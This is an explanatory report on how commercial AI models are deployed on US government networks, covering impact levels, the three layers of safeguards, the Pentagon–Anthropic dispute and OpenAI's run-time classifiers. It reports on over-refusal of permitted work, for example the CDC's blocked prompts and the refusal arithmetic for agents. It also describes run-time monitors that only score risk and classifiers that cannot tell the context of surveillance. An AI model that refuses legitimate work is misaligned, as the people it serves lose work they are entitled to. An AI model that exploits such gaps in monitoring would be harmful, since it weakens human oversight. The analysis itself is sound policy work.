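# Deploying AI models on classified and unclassified government networks: safeguards, access and oversight

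## Classified and unclassified networks, and the safeguards AI models carry

Since 2024 the United States government has been installing commercial AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on its own networks. Some are ordinary office networks on which staff write memos and file travel claims. Others carry intelligence reports and war plans and can't be reached from the public internet. The companies that build the models place limits on their use. A public chatbot will usually refuse to help make a nerve agent, and its terms of service forbid many other uses. When a government installs the same model on its own network, officials and companies have to decide which of these limits still apply, who may use the model, and who can check afterwards what people did with it.

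Other governments face the same choices, but most of the public evidence is American. Much of it concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). President Trump ordered the department to rename itself the Department of War in 2025, but a full change of name requires an act of Congress. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, led to public court filings and a good deal of anonymous briefing.

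### Levels of secrecy

American officials mark classified information confidential, secret or top secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, bases the level on how much a leak could hurt national security: "damage" for confidential, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Some projects, known as special access programs, also keep their own lists of who is admitted. Agencies must also protect some information that isn't classified, such as personnel files. This is called controlled unclassified information, or CUI.

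To read a classified document, a person must have both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. A need to know means that the person's current work requires the specific information. For example, a top secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who tracks North Korean shipping to read the files of a submarine programme.

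Classified information also travels on its own networks. SIPRNet carries secret material and JWICS top secret, while NIPRNet handles unclassified work. People often call the separation from the internet an air gap, although files do cross it, either on discs that staff carry or through filtering devices that inspect each transfer. The separation matters for AI models because it limits the developer's access. A commercial chatbot runs in data centres that its developer can reach at any time, so the developer can update it or switch it off within hours. On an air-gapped network, a copy of the model has to run inside the network, where the developer's ordinary staff cannot see it remotely.

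The Pentagon plans to put models on all of these networks. James Mazol, a senior research official there, said in September 2026 that frontier models (the most capable ones on the market) would spread from the CUI network to SIPRNet, then JWICS, then special access programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

The models run on cloud computers, and the Pentagon also grades cloud systems by impact level, or IL. The first four definitions below come from the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing. The tasks are illustrations.

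| Level | What the system may hold | An everyday task at that level |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information outside the CUI rules | Rewriting a recruiting web page |
| IL4 | CUI | Summarising a stack of staff evaluations |
| IL5 | CUI that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | Reconciling supply and maintenance reports for a fleet of trucks |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Condensing overnight intelligence reports into a one-page briefing |
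| IL7 | More sensitive classified information | Comparing intercepted messages with satellite images |

DISA's guide only covers classification levels up to secret, so it doesn't define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

The levels differ mostly in their infrastructure and in who may administer them. At IL2, users reach the system over the cloud company's internet connection, and the Pentagon relies on the protections the company gives every customer. From IL4 upward, traffic passes through an access point the Pentagon controls, and administrators must be US citizens, nationals or "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. At IL6, DISA accepts only clouds reserved for government, either standing alone or connected to secret networks. A DISA rule,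 available in STIG Viewer's *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering* (2024), also requires the data to be kept on dedicated equipment in buildings fit for classified work.

At every level, DISA requires that the Pentagon be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls, partly to keep the cloud company's employees from reading it. This can limit what an outside company sees even at levels where nothing is secret.

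### Three layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model does or what people use it for. AI companies rely on three sorts.

Developers train some safeguards into the model itself by rewarding some responses and penalising others until it tends to refuse certain requests. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so every copy of the model has it. However, a reworded request sometimes gets through.

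Run-time safeguards are software separate from the model. Often they are smaller AI models that check prompts before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user, and can block either. Someone has to install them on every network where the main model runs, and whoever operates them can loosen them or turn them off without changing the main model.

The usage policy is the list of permitted and forbidden uses in the contract. It does not enforce itself. It depends on people complying with it, or on someone noticing a violation and having the power to act on it.

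To see how the layers fit together, suppose an analyst at a military headquarters uploads a spreadsheet of phone locations that the agency bought from a data broker. The analyst asks the model to list everyone who attended last Saturday's demonstration, with home addresses.

A run-time filter checks the prompt first. If its developers tuned it to catch malware and chemical weapons, it will let a question about a spreadsheet through. The model's training may then produce a refusal or a question about legal authority. The model may also produce the list, because sorting rows by place and time resembles many harmless office tasks. A second filter may then check the answer, but it would miss the same kinds of misuse as the first.

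Once the list is on the analyst's screen, the usage policy is the only safeguard left. If the contract forbids mass surveillance of citizens, the agency may be in breach of it. Nothing flags the breach automatically, so a person has to read the log, recognise what happened and complain, and the developer may have no access to the log. If the contract instead has an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows, the only question is whether the search was legal, and the developer's own view of surveillance is irrelevant.

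The statement "the safeguards were removed" is incomplete without naming the layer that was removed. An agency can negotiate the removal of the usage policy and still find that the model refuses requests from its staff. A written ban can also remain in force when the model itself complies with any request.

### Who does what

Almost every deployment involves five parties. The developer trained the model, and the host runs it on a cloud or other system that the government has approved. The agency buys the service and is responsible for its use, and the user is the person typing. Overseers check on the other four from some distance. They are inspectors general, congressional committees, courts and the press, which has much less access than the rest.

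Anthropic developed Claude, but the model reached the Pentagon's classified networks inside Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system from the defence contractor Palantir. Palantir was therefore the intermediary between Anthropic and the soldiers using Claude. In other cases one company fills two roles, as Google does by both training Gemini and selling the cloud service on which it runs.

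The distinction matters in practice because DISA wrote its guide for cloud services in general and divides security duties between the cloud provider and the agency. When an agency buys a finished application, the provider secures the software and the machines, and the agency manages its data, settings and users' identities. They must put this division in writing. A developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud has no fixed role in this arrangement and must get any role it wants by contract.

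### GenAI.mil, the standard unclassified case

Most Pentagon staff encounter these models on GenAI.mil, a web portal for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini for Government. According to the Department of War's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), every tool on the portal is certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5), and civilians, contractors and military personnel may all use it. Together, these groups number more than three million people. According to the same announcement, Gemini would check its answers against Google Search, which requires a connection to the open internet.

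The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal added two more models on 31 August 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's Grok offered under the name Starshield AI. Both have IL5 accreditation, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data. Claude was also on the original list, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

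The Department of War describes office uses for these models. Its release on ChatGPT Mil mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration, and its release on Grok gives market research for buyers and supply chains for logisticians as examples. The military version of ChatGPT is also installed separately from the public one. An unnamed defence official explained in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that controlled unclassified information (CUI) "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers had to build a separate environment for it, starting in February. OpenAI and Pentagon officials, speaking anonymously, told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, but a contract term would be a stronger assurance than this statement of intent.

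Use of the portal has grown quickly, by the Pentagon's own count. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported a million users after two months, and the total reached 1.7 million by the end of August. In late September, Mazol repeated the 1.7 million figure and added that about half a million people used the tools nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared within about a day. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so Mazol was probably quoting the August figure. On either figure, a majority of the department has at least tried the portal.

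*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who said they could do in twenty minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not connect to the official's inbox and gave other software no access. Those limits come from the network and the way the Pentagon has set up the service, not from restrictions on what the model will discuss.

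### Secrecy and strictness vary separately

In February 2026, AI models on unclassified government networks generally had fewer safeguards than those on classified networks.

That month Reuters' *Exclusive-Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (Jeans and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted the leading AI companies to offer their tools on classified networks without many of their standard restrictions. According to two unnamed people, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told executives at a White House event that the military wanted the models on both classified and unclassified networks. OpenAI had already agreed to remove many of its usual user restrictions for GenAI.mil, an unclassified system, though some remained, and Google and xAI had made similar deals. Only Anthropic's model was then available in classified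 settings, through other companies, and Anthropic's usage policy still bound the government there.

Jeans and Seetharaman did not list the restrictions that OpenAI gave up or say which layer they belonged to. OpenAI wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the models on the portal have safeguards "at the model and platform level" while "supporting all lawful uses". Most likely, OpenAI relaxed its usage policy and kept some trained-in and run-time safeguards, but neither source confirms this. OpenAI also told Reuters that the deal covered only unclassified use and that classified use would require a new or modified agreement.

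DISA defines impact levels by the kind of information in a system and the harm that would follow if that information leaked, changed or became unavailable. The level does not depend on which questions a model will answer, so a model could run at IL5 whether it refuses half of a soldier's questions or none of them.

Lifting restrictions on an unclassified office network seems to matter less for weapons than for surveillance. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who says people there will use the tool to make PowerPoint slides faster and are "not going to be developing autonomous weapons." That seems right, because mission planning and targeting happen on classified networks, where researchers warned Reuters that a model's mistakes could be deadly. But controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes personal records, and location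 data from a broker need not be classified, so an analyst could use a model for surveillance from an IL5 terminal.

A network's classification level still gives a fair idea of the stakes and of who can monitor the model's use, but how strict the model and its contract are has to be checked separately for each deployment.

### Timeline

- **November 2024:** Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announce that Claude will run in Palantir's IL6 environment.
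- **9 December 2025:** GenAI.mil opens at IL5 with Gemini for Government.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI agrees to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic becomes public.
- **1 May 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for IL6 and IL7 networks.
- **31 August 2026:** ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government join GenAI.mil.
- **10 September 2026:** Michael says that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work has moved off Anthropic's models.

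## Getting a model approved, delivered and running on a classified network

A model needs several approvals before anyone can use it on a classified network. Officials vet the company that made it, the staff who will handle it, the computers it will run on and finally the model itself. Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company sued the government and the court's ruling describes how Claude reached the Pentagon's systems (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, August 2026). Nearly all of those details come from Anthropic's evidence, but the government did not dispute them.

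### Clearing the company and its staff

Before a company can see classified information, it needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people and companies for the Pentagon. A government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and investigators then look at who owns and runs it, partly to find foreign influence. The court put the vetting for Anthropic's top secret clearance at 18 months. Employees who will see classified information also need their own clearances.

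The number of cleared employees a developer needs depends on how much work it plans to do after delivery. Anthropic handed its model to the Pentagon or the main contractor, then only responded to feedback and requests. OpenAI wants a larger role, and in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) it promised cleared engineers to help government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract amendment of 27 February allows the engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The Intercept obtained the amendment through a freedom of information lawsuit and quotes it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

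Unclassified work doesn't require a facility clearance, so a developer can start selling there while the vetting for classified work goes on.

### Choosing a host

Few AI developers own a facility approved for classified information, so most install their models on another organization's system. The host has already satisfied officials about its locks, encryption and staff, so the developer doesn't have to repeat much of that work. CDO Magazine reported that Amazon Web Services presents this to agencies as an alternative to "months navigating complex security protocols".

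The host also determines where a model can be used. Anthropic's product page, *Claude for government*, lists Claude on Google's Vertex AI as approved for FedRAMP High but not for classified work. (FedRAMP is the federal government's shared programme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest grade.) On Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic offers Claude for FedRAMP High and IL5 work, and a separate set of "Gov models" for classified work. Even Claude for Government, a product Anthropic sells under its own name, runs inside Palantir's approved system.

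The Pentagon was probably using Claude for classified work before the model had general approval for the department's unclassified work. According to the court, the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Partners such as Palantir already had approved systems to run it on. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* said that only people working in classified environments could use these models. Claude received FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval, all for unclassified work, only in June. The highest classification level at which Claude could run is less certain. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that Claude Gov could run at top secret, but relies on an unnamed person for this.

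Models usually run in a classified commercial cloud, a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon builds for government customers and isolates from its public data centres. Anthropic lists Claude as available in Amazon's secret region, at IL6. One installation there can serve many agencies.

An agency can also run a model on its own computer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine, which has 2,560 Nvidia superchips. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages.

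The remaining option is a device in the field, such as a laptop at a patrol base or a computer inside a drone. It works without a connection, which is useful where an enemy jams radio signals, but it can run only a fairly small model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can copy them onto such a device. A Meta policy director quoted by CDO Magazine recommended the models for "secure or disconnected environments".

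| | Classified commercial cloud | Government-owned machine | Device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hardware | The cloud company's cleared staff | The agency or laboratory | The unit that carries it |
| Example | Claude in Amazon's secret region | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | A small open-weight model on a laptop |
| Largest practical model | Frontier models | Frontier models, if the machine is big enough | Small models |
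| What happens if the link fails | Remote users lose the model | Remote users lose the model | The model keeps working |
| How the developer can intervene | Through the host, if the contract allows | Through the agency, if the contract allows | Hardly at all until someone reconnects or returns the device |

When a model is hosted in a cloud, the developer can monitor and control it only as far as the contract and the host allow. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. OpenAI, which also uses a cloud, says it will run and update its own filters there.

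### Could a weapon call a model in the cloud?

OpenAI will supply its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and will not install them on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field. It bases one of its main promises on this restriction, arguing that its agreement cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment".

This argument has some merit. A drone chasing a moving vehicle has to correct its course many times a second and keep flying when the enemy jams its radio. A large model in a distant data centre is no use for either. Existing weapons also seem to fit this pattern. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips.

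The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, regardless of where the computer is located.

Suppose a surveillance drone sends a photograph over a satellite link every ten seconds. A program on a classified server uses the model to check each one for a missile launcher. When the model detects one, the program sends the coordinates to an armed drone circling nearby, and that drone's own simple guidance system carries out the strike. Nobody has approved the strike, and the model ran only in the cloud. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter against a parked launcher.

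The military already uses remote models close to this point. In March 2026, as The Intercept recounts, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A model can therefore influence what a weapon hits without being installed on it, though this doesn't mean Claude ordered a strike on its own.

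Cloud-only hosting therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical, especially fast ones and those meant for places with poor connections, but it doesn't rule out autonomous weapons altogether. It may also give OpenAI a chance to block a forbidden use, but in the example above its filters would receive only a photograph and a question about a vehicle. OpenAI treats hosting as one protection among several, and its contract has a separate clause on autonomous weapons. None of this prevents the Pentagon from putting another developer's open-weight model on a drone.

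### Moving the weights across the gap

On an unclassified government cloud, engineers can load a new model over an encrypted connection. On an air-gapped network, staff have to bring the weights across the gap, often on portable drives. They typically scan the drives for malicious code and check whether anything changed on the way by comparing a digital fingerprint of the copy with that of the original.

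An OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The guards were presumably there to protect OpenAI's interests, since the weights contained no government secrets but would have been worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign state. Researchers first used the model for general science, and the laboratory moved the supercomputer, Venado, onto a secure network in August. If that account is right, the model was already installed on Venado when the computer moved to the secure network.

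A model doesn't change after it is delivered. The court found that developers can't patch Claude like ordinary software and have to train a new model and replace the old one completely. The replacement then goes through delivery and testing again, so classified users can easily fall behind the public. In January 2025, OpenAI promised Los Alamos "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, with Microsoft helping to install it. On 28 August, the laboratory announced that it was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model, o3, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks earlier.

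### Testing

Anthropic tests its models before it hands them over, and it says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. According to the court, the cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations before each new Claude model is approved for service. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. For instance, a tester might ask for a summary of old intelligence reports and compare it with the one an analyst wrote at the time. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise this work.

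That arrangement has advantages. The Pentagon's testers can use secret material that most of the developer's staff may not see, and they have no sales to protect. Since the weights don't change after delivery, the model that passed the test is the one people use. Still, testers can only try a sample of prompts, and a model may behave badly in a situation none of them thought of.

OpenAI may do more of the testing itself. The Pentagon's list of what OpenAI must deliver includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In the February 2026 version, which covers classified networks, the government blacked out everything under that heading. OpenAI and the Pentagon both describe an earlier, readable version as a draft. So outsiders can't tell how OpenAI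 and the Pentagon divide the testing, or whether the Pentagon repeats OpenAI's tests.

The contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025 also let the Pentagon give the companies test data based on military tasks, which should make the developers' own tests more realistic. In the contracts, the Pentagon also asks the companies to forecast the risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The same objection applies to developers grading their own models, and is a good reason to keep the agency's tests separate.

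It is hard to say how thorough the Pentagon's tests are. The undisputed evidence in Anthropic's case indicates that the Pentagon tests models, but not how many errors it finds or will accept. In July 2026 Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that his department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing. She asked what internal tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on a particular task, and pointed out that the only evidence of success in the Pentagon's May announcement was usage figures of more than 1.3 million people and tens of millions of prompts. Heavy use is poor evidence of accuracy, because people will use a convenient tool even if it is sometimes wrong.

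Testing takes time on unclassified networks as well. In mid-June, Konkel and Kelley reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to launch on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July (*ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). The model became available on 31 August, after what the news site Defense One called "months of security testing".

### Authorisation to operate, and the first users

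The test results go to an authorising official, a senior person who decides whether the agency can accept the remaining security risks. If it can, the official signs an authorisation to operate, often with conditions or an expiry date. Unclassified systems need one too. An authorisation for an IL5 system doesn't cover an IL6 system, even if both run the same model, because the machines, connections and administrators are different.

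The official is mainly concerned with security: whether an intruder could get in, whether information could leak out and whether the system will stay available. A system could do well on all three and still run a model that misreads satellite photographs. Evaluators have to catch such errors before launch, or users have to catch them afterwards.

On unclassified networks, GenAI.mil offered its first model to the whole department at once. On classified networks, people may first use a new model inside software they already know, as they did with Claude in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that users need training against automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine. She thinks access to several models would help,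 because people could compare the answers and see that the systems differ. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Keating he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would bring AI to its IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The key sentence of the announcement is that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" the systems, although the announcement as a whole reads as though they were about to be switched on.

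Breaking Defense described all eight companies' AI as approved for these networks, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that only some had contracts and others were still settling the details. The department gave no launch dates. DefenseScoop asked for more information, got no reply and reported that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the Pentagon also did not specify the products. This omission matters because the companies do very different things. OpenAI and Google develop models, as does SpaceX since its merger with xAI. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Nvidia makes chips and also publishes open models. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote her letter in July.

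Better evidence of actual use came in September, when Michael told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both, as Vincent reported. Models from at least two of the eight companies, OpenAI and SpaceX, were therefore in use on Maven. Michael gave no test results and was defending his own decision to replace Claude, so his claims about the models' quality deserve less weight than his statement that soldiers were using them.

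There is much less evidence from other countries. The journalist Jack Poulson reported that Anthropic had worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. The work might have been anything from a few meetings to installing a model, so his report doesn't establish that Australia runs Claude on a classified network.

### Dependence on one supplier

The Pentagon had relied on Claude alone for its classified work with frontier models. Michael now calls that a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. He told Vincent and other reporters that the industry's leader changes "every month", or perhaps every week. The May agreements are partly an attempt to avoid depending on one company again.

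After the government signs an agreement with a second supplier, the replacement model still has to get onto the network, pass its tests and receive authorisation, and engineers have to adjust any software they built around the old one. More than six months after the order to remove Claude, about a tenth of the Pentagon's classified AI work still ran on it.

The Pentagon can also depend on the company whose software hosts the models. When it replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, it kept Palantir's software. Soldiers using Maven can now choose between models, but a fault in Palantir's system or a dispute with the company could cut off their access to all of them.

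## Choosing which built-in safeguards to keep

When an agency installs a new model, it also gets the model's built-in refusals. Developers tune these for the general public, which includes a few people who would misuse the model. Government staff do different work and usually have better reasons for their requests, so agencies tend to want fewer refusals than the public gets. The agency and the developer then have to agree on which restrictions to loosen and in which layer of safeguards.

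### What a refusal costs

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran into this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on Anthropic's lawsuit. The court didn't describe the prompts, but someone at the agency might have asked, for example, how quickly plague would spread through a city. An epidemiologist may need to know that, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to let a chatbot discuss it with a stranger.

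Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The repair seems to have taken a while, since Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved" in its correspondence with the Pentagon, which began in December 2025. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness, or that it disliked the solution. It is unclear whether the refusals came from Claude's training or from a separate filter, and the answer would determine what Anthropic had to change.

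The government later used the episode against Anthropic at a July hearing, where Justice Department lawyer James Harlow called it an example of the Pentagon's fear that a safeguard will block a permitted use when soldiers' or civilians' safety is at stake (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model. She was right that the episode reveals little about Claude Gov, but it does show that an agency can end up with safeguards that don't suit its work and discover this only when staff start using the model.

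Refusals do more damage when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task without a person directing each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model refuses 2% of steps, and a single refusal stops the task. The chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67%, so about a third of the tasks fail. Cutting the refusal rate to 0.5% would raise the share of finished tasks to about 90%. With a 2% refusal rate and 50 steps, only about 36% would finish.

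This calculation assumes that refusals are random, but in practice they cluster around certain subjects. If every refusal fell on the same 2% of tasks, the other 98% would finish. So an agency's average refusal rate can look harmless while one small office, such as a team that studies anthrax, can hardly use the model.

Public chatbots refuse many tasks that are part of military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. People disagree about whether a model should do such work, but a military that has decided to use one for targeting will not want it to decline. A model trained for the public may also treat a page marked "secret" as a leak, even though intelligence analysts routinely read such pages. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

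### What the Pentagon asked for

In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Notebookcheck, Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That order concerned contracts. In a document from its negotiations with OpenAI, the Pentagon went further and addressed the model itself, asking for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

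Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since a model might almost never refuse a question about fuel supplies and still refuse every question about making nerve gas. The document didn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. However, a paper that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract with the same version number. The document is good evidence of the terms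 the Pentagon wanted, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI accepted them.

In Anthropic's case, by contrast, Harlow told the court for the government that the Pentagon had never asked for a special model and only wanted the existing one without outside limits, according to Parloff's summary. He also argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check whether it meets the specification, but can't do this with a model. A developer could train a new policy into the next version without telling anyone.

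Lin didn't accept that this made Anthropic a likely saboteur, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her ruling didn't settle the dispute, because in September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The worry about hidden safeguards is reasonable even if Anthropic never planned any, because a unit can only plan around refusals it knows about. Developers could help by giving agencies a list of the subjects their models tend to refuse, with measured refusal rates. Since a delivered copy of Claude doesn't change, testers could check the list before launch.

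### What each deployment keeps

The table compares the safeguards on commercial Claude with those on four models for classified work. "Court finding" marks the undisputed facts in the court's ruling.

| Deployment | Trained-in safeguards | Run-time safeguards | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Alignment training (court finding) | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene (court finding) | Standard list of forbidden uses (court finding) |
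| Claude Gov | Some alignment training (court finding, by implication); fewer refusals over classified material (company statement) | A monitor scores the risk of prompts but can't intervene (court finding) | Fewer limits than the commercial policy; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (court finding) |
| OpenAI, classified | Safety-trained models (company statement) | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates (company statement) | All lawful purposes, with three "red lines" (company statement) |
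| Google, classified | Unknown | Google must help adjust filters when the government asks (press report) | All lawful uses (press report) |
| xAI, classified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" |

The evidence is best for Claude Gov. Alignment training is the part of a model's training meant to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. The court listed this training among commercial Claude's protections and found that some of those protections "also exist on Claude Gov", but it didn't specify how much of the training the two versions share. Anthropic's assurance that Claude Gov went through its usual safety testing doesn't show this either, because two models can get different results on the same test, and Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less.

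The commercial service and Claude Gov differ more clearly in their run-time safeguards. On the commercial service, Anthropic's software can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. An analyst whose prompt scores very high still gets an immediate answer, so the monitor never interrupts legitimate work or stops misuse. Because Anthropic can't read the scores, the monitor's value depends on whether someone else reads them.

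The usage policy for the Pentagon's partners was also looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits Anthropic fought hardest to keep. Anthropic said in its complaint that the Pentagon had previously agreed to both. However, the court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy.

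Anthropic defended these limits partly by telling the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Training the model to refuse is a poor remedy for such weaknesses, because a model that mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher hasn't detected the error and so has no basis for refusing.

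### OpenAI's safety stack and Anthropic's criticism

OpenAI calls its technical safeguards its "safety stack". In its February statement on the classified agreement, OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over this stack and won't supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI says the filters it runs under the agreement, which it calls classifiers, will let it check for itself that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

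OpenAI also claimed that other developers had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov largely supports this claim. If OpenAI's classifiers work as described, its classified deployment has developer-controlled run-time checks, which Claude Gov lacks. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify whether the classifiers can block a prompt or only flag it.

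Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized the arrangement in a memo to his staff, calling safeguards of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he reasoned that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is processing describes Americans or foreigners, and whether those people consented to the data's collection.

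A spreadsheet of phone locations in Karachi has the same columns as one of phone locations in Kansas City, and a classifier may be unable to tell them apart if the locations are given only as cell tower codes. A ranked list of targets also looks the same whether an officer will spend an hour checking it or a program will send it straight to a drone.

Amodei was hardly neutral. He wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, and the percentages in it were figurative, not measured. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the memo drew criticism even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic, and that he apologised after it leaked. But his argument doesn't depend on his motives. It is strongest for limits that depend on context, including OpenAI's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is much weaker for limits on content, such as instructions for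 making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them and which a classifier can recognise from the text alone.

OpenAI can partly address this problem by running its own classifiers, which may be able to examine more than one prompt at a time. Fifty thousand searches for people's addresses in a week would look suspicious, even if each search looked innocent on its own. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers could also ask an analyst where a spreadsheet came from. But these measures work only if the Pentagon lets OpenAI's staff and software see enough of what Pentagon users do.

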